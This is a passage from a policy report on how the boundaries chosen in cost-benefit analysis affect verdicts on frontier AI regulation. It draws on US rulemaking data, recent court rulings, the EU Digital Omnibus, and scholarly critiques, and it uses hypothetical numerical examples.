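| All except adults' blood pressure | About 5.6 | Yes |
| Car maintenance only | About 3 | Yes |

An analyst who refused to put a price on health would still have approved the rule. The benefits also came quickly and the estimates covered only a few years, so the discount rate could hardly have mattered.

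Rejections that hold up when the boundary changes are harder to find. Hahn and Tetlock describe a study of a 1990 law that made airlines retire noisy aircraft early. The researchers put the cost at $10 billion and the benefit at $5 billion, based on the higher value of quieter homes. To reverse the verdict, a supporter would have to find another $5 billion in benefits outside the boundary, or show that people value quiet twice as much as the researchers assumed. Either is possible, so this is a weaker example than unleaded gasoline.

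Many American rules seem to have benefits well above their costs. Hahn and Tetlock used official figures to examine 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had put a dollar value on a substantial part of the costs and benefits. They found that only 14 were likely to fail a cost-benefit test. In the years before 2001, benefits averaged about five times the costs. A rule with that ratio would still pass if an analyst excluded three quarters of its benefits.

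These numbers are less reassuring for frontier AI because they leave out rules whose benefits agencies could not put a dollar value on. In 2003 and 2004 alone, such rules cost more than $3 billion. Many concerned homeland security, and a frontier AI rule that guards against rare, deliberate attacks has more in common with them than with a rule on unleaded gasoline.

A frontier rule could still get a robust verdict if it caused little delay and cost little to comply with. If the invented rule caused no delay and still prevented as much harm, it would pass under every boundary in the first table as long as compliance cost less than $150 million a year, the value of the harm it prevents from released products. If the analyst counted only that harm and only residents, compliance would have to cost less than $60 million a year. Laws that only require developers to publish and report probably cost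 less and cause less delay than a licensing system would. They may also prevent much less harm, so their low cost does not guarantee that they would pass.

### Disagreement about probabilities

People who agree on the boundary can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. The table below varies that chance and keeps all the other figures for the invented rule, including the assumption that the rule removes a tenth of the risk.

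| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Everyone counts, $ million | Only residents count, $ million | Everyone counts, but catastrophe is left out, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −450 | −315 | −550 |
| 0.05% | −50 | −215 | −550 |
| 0.1% | +450 | −90 | −550 |
| 1% | +9,450 | +2,160 | −550 |

The rule breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.055 percent if everyone counts and 0.136 percent if only residents count. Counting foreigners therefore changes the verdict only for someone whose estimate is between those two figures. Informed people disagree much more widely than that, so over most of the range, the probability matters more than who counts. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should support the rule whether or not foreigners count, and someone who puts it at 0.01 percent should oppose it either way.

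Leaving catastrophe out altogether has a larger effect, because it reverses the verdict for everyone who would count the whole world and who puts the risk above 0.055 percent. It changes the total exactly as setting the probability to zero would, so readers can easily mistake one for the other. They can tell the two apart by asking what evidence would change the analyst's mind. If outside evaluators found twice as many dangerous flaws as anyone expected, an analyst who had judged the risk to be low should raise the estimate, but one who left catastrophe out on principle, for instance because the agency only counts harms with a track record, would have no estimate to raise. Likewise, an analyst who excludes foreigners would not start counting them after learning that the disaster would kill more of them.

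More testing and better incident data can narrow a disagreement about probability, but not one about where to draw the system boundary. Many disputes over frontier rules probably involve both, and participants would save time by saying which one they are arguing about at a given point.

Estimates can also be wrong. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts for public investments with the results and found the forecasts inaccurate and biased. Projects cost more than planned and delivered less. By contrast, Hahn and Tetlock report a government comparison of 47 regulations in which agencies had overestimated costs slightly more often than they underestimated them. The agencies had also overestimated benefits much more often than they underestimated them. A 1987 rule on workplace formaldehyde delivered at most a tenth of its expected benefits, at half the expected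 cost. Errors of that size would turn the invented rule's +$450 million into −$275 million with no change of boundary. The 47 rules were not a random sample, though, and another researcher found that small changes to the list could drastically change the conclusion.

### Do officials follow the result?

So far, "verdict" has meant whether the total is positive or negative. Whether a government adopts the rule is a separate question, and the boundary can decide it only if officials see the total before they make up their minds and then act on it. Officials may also choose the rule before economists write the analysis. The economists then know which answer their superiors want, and that may influence where they draw the boundary.

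Much of the evidence from American rulemaking is consistent with this reversed order. According to OIRA's records up to 2019, agencies withdrew about 6 percent of the rules they sent to the White House for review, and OIRA formally sent back fewer than 1 percent. The 6 percent figure overstates how often a poor analysis stops a rule at this stage, because agencies also withdraw rules for political reasons and can resubmit them after changes.

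In most cases, regulators gave no net total that a boundary choice could have reversed. Cecot and Hahn (2020), in *Transparency in Agency Cost–Benefit Analysis*, examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of them, or 22 percent. Hahn and Tetlock cite a similar finding that 69 percent of 74 analyses of environmental rules gave no figure for net benefits. The European Commission did worse. Of its first 70 impact assessments of major proposals, up to June 2005, 13 percent gave a best estimate of net benefits and 4 percent gave a range.

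*Continuity, change, and priorities* (Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall, 2013) found that the quality of analysis from 2008 to 2010 was generally low but varied widely, and was much lower for rules about federal spending and revenue than for other rules. A frontier AI rule would not be about federal spending or revenue, so its analysis might be better than average.

Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, avoided the problem with spending rules by studying only rules that require or forbid something. They examined 126 such rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later adopted. For 53 (42 percent), the agency explained how the analysis had affected its decision. For the rest, it either didn't mention using the analysis or claimed to have used it without saying how. Officials may have used an analysis without saying so, or credited it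 with an influence it didn't have, though the researchers think an agency would rarely write a detailed explanation if it hadn't relied on the work.

Another test is whether the review screens out poor rules. Hahn and Tetlock describe a study of 69 proposals from 1967 to 1991 that compared what each would cost per life saved. The rejected rules were only slightly more expensive than the adopted ones, and final rules were no better value than proposed ones. A Cato Institute article discusses why requiring agencies to analyze rules has neither halted regulation nor made it more efficient. One simple answer is that agencies often treat the analysis as paperwork.

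Boundary choices do not always decide the verdict. The Reagan administration had planned to abolish the limits on leaded gasoline, but adopted stricter ones after a cost-benefit analysis. Christopher DeMuth, the official in charge of the review, later recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone". The benefits of stricter limits exceeded the costs by so much that no choice of boundary could have hidden the difference.

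Analysis seems to change the details of rules more often than it decides whether they survive. In 2006, White House reviewers accepted 69 percent of rules only after changes, though some of the changes may have been trivial. Economists who worked on 12 environmental rules said that their analysis had lowered the costs of all 12 and raised the benefits of five, though they were judging their own work and were probably somewhat optimistic. Some of them also said that the analysis had helped to settle how strict a rule should be but had not usually changed how the agency framed the problem. That framing includes much of what this report calls the boundary, so in those cases the boundary was probably set before the economists could affect it.

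The studies also miss rules that officials abandon early. An agency that knows a proposal will do badly in a cost-benefit analysis may never send it to the White House. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent could be the most important effect of the whole system, though they can't measure it. Carrigan and colleagues' sample also leaves out these proposals, because it contains only rules that agencies eventually adopted.

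None of this directly shows that officials choose boundaries to fit a decision, since an economist who writes the analysis late could still draw the boundary honestly. The clearest evidence comes from changes of government. In 2017, under a president who had promised deregulation, the EPA proposed replacing its global estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, about $40, with a domestic one of $1 to $6. The damage had not changed, and the agency gave no reason for the switch. The reversals of Circular A-4 in 2023 and 2025 also followed elections. The timing suggests that politics influences the boundary at least as much as the boundary influences policy, though a government can sincerely believe that only residents should count.

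The question hardly arises for the frontier laws already enacted, because the states were not required to commission a full cost-benefit analysis and the EU's assessment predates its frontier duties. Legislators may have had their own narrow or wide view of what mattered, but they did not derive it from a calculation.

### Courts and the White House since 2024

Courts could make cost-benefit analysis matter more. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must find the best reading of an unclear law themselves, rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, argue that this practically forces agencies to weigh costs against benefits. Many laws direct an agency to regulate where "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case that *Loper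 Bright* cites twice, that a rule is not appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good.

Graham and Noe also point to *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), in which the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency had not responded properly to comments. They expect judges to demand more than an agency's word that a rule is worth its cost. Both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, Graham as its head, and they openly favor cost-benefit analysis, so they may be too quick to see a trend. But some recent lower court rulings do fit their prediction. In 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down a rule on endangered species because the agency had not weighed its benefits and costs. In 2026, another Texas court struck down a Federal Trade Commission rule on the information that companies must file before a merger. The rule had tripled the cost of filing, and the court found that the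 commission had neither shown adequate benefits nor considered cheaper alternatives.

The merger case is more worrying for frontier AI because it concerned a duty to give the government information, and the benefits of safety frameworks and incident reports are just as hard to estimate. Judges used to be more forgiving. In 2013, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule on collecting data to help prevent financial crises, and said the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Both recent decisions come from trial courts in Texas, which relied on an earlier ruling by the appeals court above them, so it is too early to say whether judges elsewhere will follow.

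Courts pay particular attention to boundaries. Carrigan and colleagues cite a review of 38 appeals court decisions, which concluded that judges generally check whether an agency has left out a whole category of costs or benefits. They are more reluctant to second-guess the estimates, especially on complicated science. An agency that adopted the invented rule and ignored its $600 million delay cost would run a serious legal risk, even if its estimate of compliance costs were perfect. Leaving out a benefit can be just as risky. In a later review of cases where courts struck down some part of an agency's decision, 56 percent of the rulings suggested that the agency had regulated too little, and 44 percent that it had regulated too much.

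Whether an agency explains how it used its analysis affects its risk of losing in court. In Carrigan and colleagues' sample, courts struck down at least part of 23 rules, or 18 percent. The researchers scored the quality of each rule's analysis from 0 to 20. When the agency had explained how it used the analysis, each extra point was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point lower chance of losing. Without an explanation, quality made no detectable difference. Explaining clearly increased the risk only when the analysis was very poor, with a score of five or less.

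This correlation rests on a small number of defeats, and courts may have struck down some of the rules for reasons unrelated to economics. It still suggests that an agency with a bad analysis was safer in court if it didn't discuss it, which is an unfortunate incentive. The newer rulings may weaken that incentive, because an agency can now lose for failing to weigh costs and benefits at all.

In February 2025, President Trump also extended White House review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, many of which had done little or no cost-benefit analysis. If one of them wrote a frontier AI rule, it would now have to defend its analysis to OIRA before publishing the rule. The analysis would have more chances to influence the decision, but the president would also have more control over what goes into it.

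The president has already used that control in the order requiring agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. The order's budget excludes benefits, so adding internal use or catastrophe to the analysis of the hypothetical rule would not reduce the savings an agency must find to offset the compliance costs.

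## Can a boundary be drawn fairly?

Politicians may redraw the boundary after each election, and Bernard Harcourt, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks experts can't draw it neutrally either. *The Systems Fallacy* (Harcourt, 2018) takes its title from his term for the mistaken belief that cost-benefit analysis is neutral and objective. In his view, an analyst makes political choices before estimating anything, because someone has to decide what the analysis is about.

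### Five choices before the first estimate

Harcourt traces cost-benefit analysis to military planning rather than to welfare economics. In an earlier talk with the same main title, Harcourt (2016) described how a technique called systems analysis matured at the height of the Cold War and then spread from defense strategy to government policy and criminal justice. Steve Gold, who reviewed the 2018 article for Jotwell, reports that Harcourt thinks the technique worked well enough for physical objects. An air force that compares two bombers knows roughly what a bomber is for. Social problems don't come with a definition, so the analyst has to supply one by making five choices. For a frontier AI rule, they might look like this:

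| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | A market for software | A country's defenses against attack |
| Where are its boundaries? | Residents and released products | Everyone, and internal use too |
| What is the objective? | The largest total gain | The smallest chance of catastrophe |
| Which alternatives does the analyst compare? | A voluntary code and mandatory tests | Those two, plus licensing and a ban |
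| What is the criterion for success? | Net benefit in money | No group faces more than a set level of risk |

Disputes over foreigners, internal use and delay all belong in the row on boundaries. Two analysts could settle all of these and still disagree because they made the other four choices differently. A later release looks like lost output if the system is a software market, but like ordinary caution if the system is a country's defenses, since armies don't count the months spent testing a missile as a loss to consumers.

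Harcourt also describes a feedback loop in which the analysis determines the policy, the policy moves money and other resources, and this changes how people live and which political values prevail. He is most offended that technocrats can impose values on a society this way without anyone noticing.

Welfare economists reply that if people care about fairness, it is part of their welfare, so a broad enough measure of welfare will include it. Gold associates this reply with Kaplow and Shavell, who would leave redistribution to the tax system. Suppose ten million people would each pay $3 a year to know that hiring programs treat applicants equally. The analyst would bring equal treatment inside the boundary by adding $30 million a year to the benefits.

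Harcourt answers that such a complete measure exists only in theory. A real analysis deals with one problem that somebody has selected, so someone must still make the five choices. The best policy within the selected system can make people worse off overall. Suppose the cheapest way to prevent cyberattacks is for developers to keep and search every user's conversations. An assessment limited to cyber losses would favor this policy, even if users valued their lost privacy more than everything the policy saved.

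Gold finds this persuasive but doubts both of Harcourt's remedies. One is to limit policy analysis to a single dimension, such as the number of deaths, so the analyst doesn't have to build a whole system. Gold objects that choosing the dimension is itself a political judgment, and that other variables would soon return because they affect the chosen one. Harcourt's other remedy is to make the analysis openly political and take power back from the technocrats. Gold likes the aim but, writing in 2019, thought overbearing technocrats might not be society's biggest problem when politicians were spinning "alternative facts". The reversals of Circular A-4 are a mild example of how open politics can show everyone who moved a boundary but not keep it in place for long.

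Harcourt shows that no boundary is neutral, but that doesn't mean all boundaries are equally good or that analysts should stop calculating. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita criticizes the way governments use numbers, but argues in Boston Review that numbers make a claim easier to contest because they show what it is based on. For example, critics of the €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act could find out where it came from because the underlying study included its yearly figures.

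Gold also quotes Cass Sunstein, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, who said in 2018 that the fundamental divisions "involve issues of fact, not values". Gold thinks this is true only sometimes. The claim holds for disputes over how likely a catastrophe is, but not for disputes over whether to count one at all.

### Leaving some effects to voters

In *What's in, what's out?*, Daniel Acland, a public policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, looks for a principle that would tell analysts what to include. He starts by noting that analysts apply the usual definition of cost-benefit analysis inconsistently. Under that definition, an analysis counts every effect that people would pay to get or avoid. People would pay to protect rights and reduce inequality, yet analysts normally leave both out.

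Acland would count an effect only if it should be subject to consumer sovereignty, the principle that society should defer to what the affected people want, as measured by what they would pay. This test would include the price of a faster chatbot but exclude a right to vote, because a person's vote shouldn't depend on how much anyone would pay for it.

Suppose a rule stops a frontier model from favoring one political party. 
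If 40 million users like the bias and would each pay $5 a year to keep it, while 20 million dislike it and would each pay $8 a year to remove it, then under the usual definition the rule takes away $200 million of value a year and creates $160 million. That is a net cost of $40 million, before counting the developer's engineering costs. If the users who like the bias became richer and were willing to pay twice as much, the net cost would rise to $240 million. Under Acland's principle, the analyst still counts the engineering costs but can leave out what users would pay, on the grounds that citizens should decide by argument and voting how a widely used model presents politics.

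The principle handles this case better than the usual definition does, but it still leaves a political choice. A critic could argue that consumer sovereignty should govern because a chatbot is like a newspaper, which readers are free to choose for its politics. The critic and the analyst would then at least be debating the right question, which is when society should defer to consumers.

Acland defends a strict boundary by arguing that including an effect that doesn't belong is a worse mistake than leaving out one that does. This is reasonable if officials also read about the effects outside the total. It is less convincing if they look only at the final figure, because effects without a price can then easily be overlooked. The principle is also hard to apply to catastrophe. How much people would pay to lower their own risk of death seems to be up to them, but whether a company may expose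 them to that risk without their consent is a question of rights.

### Asking who is missing

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, examined boundaries by asking about people rather than effects. In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), he proposed twelve questions for examining any plan, in four groups: who benefits, who decides, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. Ulrich asks each question twice, first about how things are and then about how they ought to be. A critic can then object to specific differences between the two answers.

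His questions work well on the EU's Digital Omnibus, whose savings the European Commission counted without pricing the protection people would lose. The Commission's table lists companies and public authorities as the beneficiaries. The Commission drafted the changes, and the European Parliament and the member governments decided on them. On the question of knowledge, EDRi, a digital-rights network that opposes the package, complains in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the Commission relied on selected "reality checks" and on meetings that gave industry a disproportionate say. A few civil society groups attended, and they came closest to representing someone whom a hiring program will wrongly reject in 2027. EDRi's opposition may make its account of the meetings one-sided, but the Commission's table omits the losses, as one would expect if those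 who gained supplied most of the evidence.

Ulrich wanted people without technical training to be able to challenge experts. A nurse who can't evaluate a model can still ask why an assessment of medical AI consulted no hospitals, and knowing more about models won't help the expert answer. Ulrich's questions are less useful once everyone is included, because they provide no way to choose between conflicting answers and no estimate of costs or benefits. The victims of a disaster in 2040 also can't attend a hearing today, so someone has to choose a representative for them, and critics can then ask Ulrich's questions about that choice.

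### When the worst case does not fit

In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Gibson and Tang (2025) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis does not easily fit AI rules whose costs and benefits are very uncertain and which address a "near-existential risk". They consider alternatives including break-even analysis and the precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against a serious threat before they have proof. They would also borrow a standardized measure of regulatory risk from environmental regulation, and they want more rigorous qualitative reasoning where effects cannot be quantified.

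*The Empty Call for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Financial Regulation* makes a related argument about banks. It holds that cost-benefit analysis suits health and environmental rules because chemistry, biology and physics keep the underlying system fairly stable. Regulation helped to create the financial system, and banks adapt to each new rule, so an analyst can't assume the system will stay the same. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, because a rule can change which models developers build and where they release them, but not how a virus infects people.

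Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution. That advice leaves open which danger to be cautious about. A regulator worried about biological weapons would hold a model back, while one worried about patients who die waiting for new medicines would release it. A regulator has to decide which of these harms is inside the boundary before applying the precautionary principle.

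Their other main suggestion is to treat regulation as an investment with real options, a finance term for the right to change a project later. A government can delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule as evidence arrives. Suppose a licensing rule would cost $300 million a year for ten years. There is a 30 percent chance that frontier models are dangerous enough for the rule to prevent $800 million of harm a year, and a 70 percent chance that it would prevent only $50 million. On average, the rule would prevent $275 million of harm a year, for a net loss of $25 million a year. After two years, however, officials may know which case they are in. A smaller rule that only requires reports would cost $20 million a year.

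| What the government does | Total if the facts come out anyway, $ million | Total if they come out only through developers' reports, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Never regulates | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts licensing for all ten years | −250 | −250 |
| Adopts licensing, and repeals it after two years if the danger is small | +1,150 | +1,150 |
| Waits two years, then decides | +1,200 | 0 |
| Requires reports for two years, then decides | +1,160 | +1,160 |

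These totals ignore discounting. A standard analysis that compares only the top two rows would reject licensing and leave out a gain of more than $1 billion from being able to change course.

People on opposite sides of the debate use this reasoning. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* uses it to argue against passing state AI bills now. *Radical Optionality* also argues against overregulation in the short term, but says governments should build up their ability to regulate in the meantime, partly by getting better information. In the example, waiting is best if the facts will come out anyway, and worthless if officials can learn them only from developers. *The Value of Waiting* says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That seems a better argument for a reporting requirement than for no law at all, though the article would leave such risks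 to the federal government.

The example also assumes that governments use their options to revise rules. If lawmakers are only 50% likely to repeal a licensing rule that proves unnecessary, the total for adopting it first falls from $1,150 million to $450 million. The option to revise a rule also doesn't help after a catastrophe, or after someone has published the weights of a dangerous model.

### Checks on the analyst

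None of these methods stops an analyst from choosing a convenient boundary, but some precautions can make it harder. The easiest is to list what the assessment leaves out and say whether each omission makes the rule look better or worse. Readers can then see, for example, that a total excludes delay or foreign victims. But the list can't include harms that nobody has imagined, and an analyst can hide the largest omission among many trivial ones.

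Break-even figures help with the second problem by showing how large each omitted effect would have to be to reverse the verdict. Suppose a rule has an estimated net benefit of $90 million a year, not counting the cost of delaying new models. If the developer releases one model a year, and each saves its users $40 million a month more than the last, a delay of two and a quarter months would cancel the benefit. This figure doesn't predict the actual delay, so readers need other information to judge whether the omission matters. It would matter if officials needed six months to approve each model, but probably not if the rule only required a report after release.

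A boundary test, which recalculates the result with one boundary changed at a time, requires an estimate for each effect. It can also miss choices that matter only in combination, as the choice about internal use did in the invented testing rule. Trying every combination becomes impractical, since 10 yes-or-no choices give 1,024 totals and 20 give more than a million. Analysts can avoid most of this work by calculating only the two extreme cases. Whoever runs the test still decides which boundaries are open to dispute, so it would be sensible to let critics nominate a few.

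Independent reviewers can catch errors that the analyst missed or chose to overlook. Flyvbjerg and Bester propose four reforms to the analysis of public investments. According to Informed Infrastructure's *Saïd Business School research finds cost-benefit analysis of public investments are highly inaccurate and biased*, these include independent audits and using normal democratic processes to bring in concerns that the analysis can't handle. This division of labor is sensible because an auditor can check whether an estimate has a source but has no special authority to decide whether to count effects on foreigners.

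But reviewers don't always insist on sources. The European Commission's reviewers passed its assessment of the AI Act without insisting on them. Reviewers also can't correct an assessment if the Commission never writes one.

Review can also narrow the boundary. Lisa Heinzerling, a former head of policy at the EPA, said that officials there constantly asked, "How can we make this acceptable to OMB?" One result is that agencies work on problems they can easily quantify, whether or not those are the most pressing. Bueno de Mesquita calls this the lamppost effect, after the person who looks for lost keys where the light is best. A reviewer who insists on good numbers could push an agency toward rules on everyday fraud and away from rules on what developers do with their models internally.

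Reviewing a rule after it takes effect can replace some forecasts with facts. Officials can check what developers spent, how long releases took and how many dangerous flaws outside evaluators found, provided someone recorded the same things before the rule started. They will still learn very little about rare disasters. The rule must also stay in force long enough to study. EU lawmakers changed the AI Act before many of its main safeguards had applied, so nobody can yet compare the 2021 cost forecasts for high-risk systems with what companies actually paid.

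### A substitute assessment that missed the AI rules

Lawmakers can also order a new impact assessment when a bill changes greatly or is proposed without one. Nobody seems to have ordered one when lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act. The European Parliament has now ordered one for part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed without a full impact assessment.

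The package consists of two proposals, one that changes the AI Act and another that covers data, privacy and cybersecurity (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). In July 2026, EDRi wrote that the Parliament had requested a substitute assessment, which EDRi discussed as part of the work on the data proposal. It said the assessment appeared to be limited in scope and not mainly about fundamental rights. *Digital Omnibus impact assessment on cookies expected in October, EU lawmaker says* (Newman, 2026) appears to be about the same study. Lawmakers worried that new rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, could reduce publishers' advertising revenue.

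So the substitute assessment does not appear to cover the changes to the AI Act, and it would have come too late for them anyway. The EU adopted those changes on 8 July and published them on 24 July, nine days before the original duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The Parliament did have some outside analysis in time. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"* reports that a study for one of its committees, published on 24 February, found that the package tended to weaken EU standards on data protection and the supervision of AI. The Parliament agreed its position on the AI part on 26 March, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. To weigh the loss of protection against the savings, lawmakers also needed to know how large that loss would be.

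The data proposal matters to frontier developers too. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that companies could, under certain conditions, rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data for training AI models. An assessment limited to cookies and advertising would leave this out. Even a substitute for a missing assessment can therefore have a boundary that excludes what matters most for AI.

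The study, which lawmakers expected by October, may still influence the Parliament. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Parliament had no position on the data proposal when the member governments agreed theirs on 21 October.

A duty to reassess also needs a clear trigger. If every amendment required a new study, opponents could delay a bill indefinitely by proposing amendments. Lawmakers could limit the duty to changes that bring in a new group of firms, add a new kind of obligation, or greatly alter the number of firms covered. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models would have met the first two conditions.

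### The case against ever wider boundaries

Most complaints about boundaries are that the assessment leaves something out. Each addition can be reasonable, but an assessment that included them all would be impossible to finish. An assessment that started when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and took as long as the average US environmental impact statement would be ready in July 2027. By then, developers would have replaced the models it described several times.

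People can also demand an assessment selectively. The original data proposal would have let people set their cookie preferences once, in their browser. AmCham Estonia (2026), a business group, reported that twelve member states had called for an impact assessment of the cookie provisions. The governments later removed the browser proposal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). EDRi says that the lack of an assessment was the reason given, and objects that nobody applied the same standard to the parts that weaken people's rights. EDRi wanted the browser settings, so it had its own reason to object. But if its account is right, the complaint is fair, because the same gap in the evidence should count equally against every part of a proposal.

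A wide boundary also gives a dishonest analyst more uncertain figures to choose. Suppose the well-documented effects of a rule add up to −$50 million, and a wider boundary adds a distant social benefit that could be worth anything from zero to $500 million. The analyst can make the rule pass by choosing a figure above $50 million, and nobody can prove the figure wrong. A narrow boundary includes fewer such figures, but an analyst can manipulate it by leaving effects out, and readers often find it harder to notice a missing effect than to question a doubtful number.

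A sensible assessment therefore lists effects widely but includes only those with reasonable evidence in the main total. The analyst can show how large each of the other effects would have to be to reverse the verdict, and stop searching when no remaining effect could plausibly do so. The analysis of American limits on leaded gasoline reached that point early because savings on car maintenance alone exceeded the cost. An analysis of frontier AI rules may never reach it, since someone can always describe a catastrophe large enough to reverse the result. In that case, the analyst can set a deadline and report the total with and without catastrophe, so that officials have to say which probability they are acting on.

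Even this arrangement would tend to make a safety rule look worse than it is, because the rule's costs are usually better documented than the harm it prevents.
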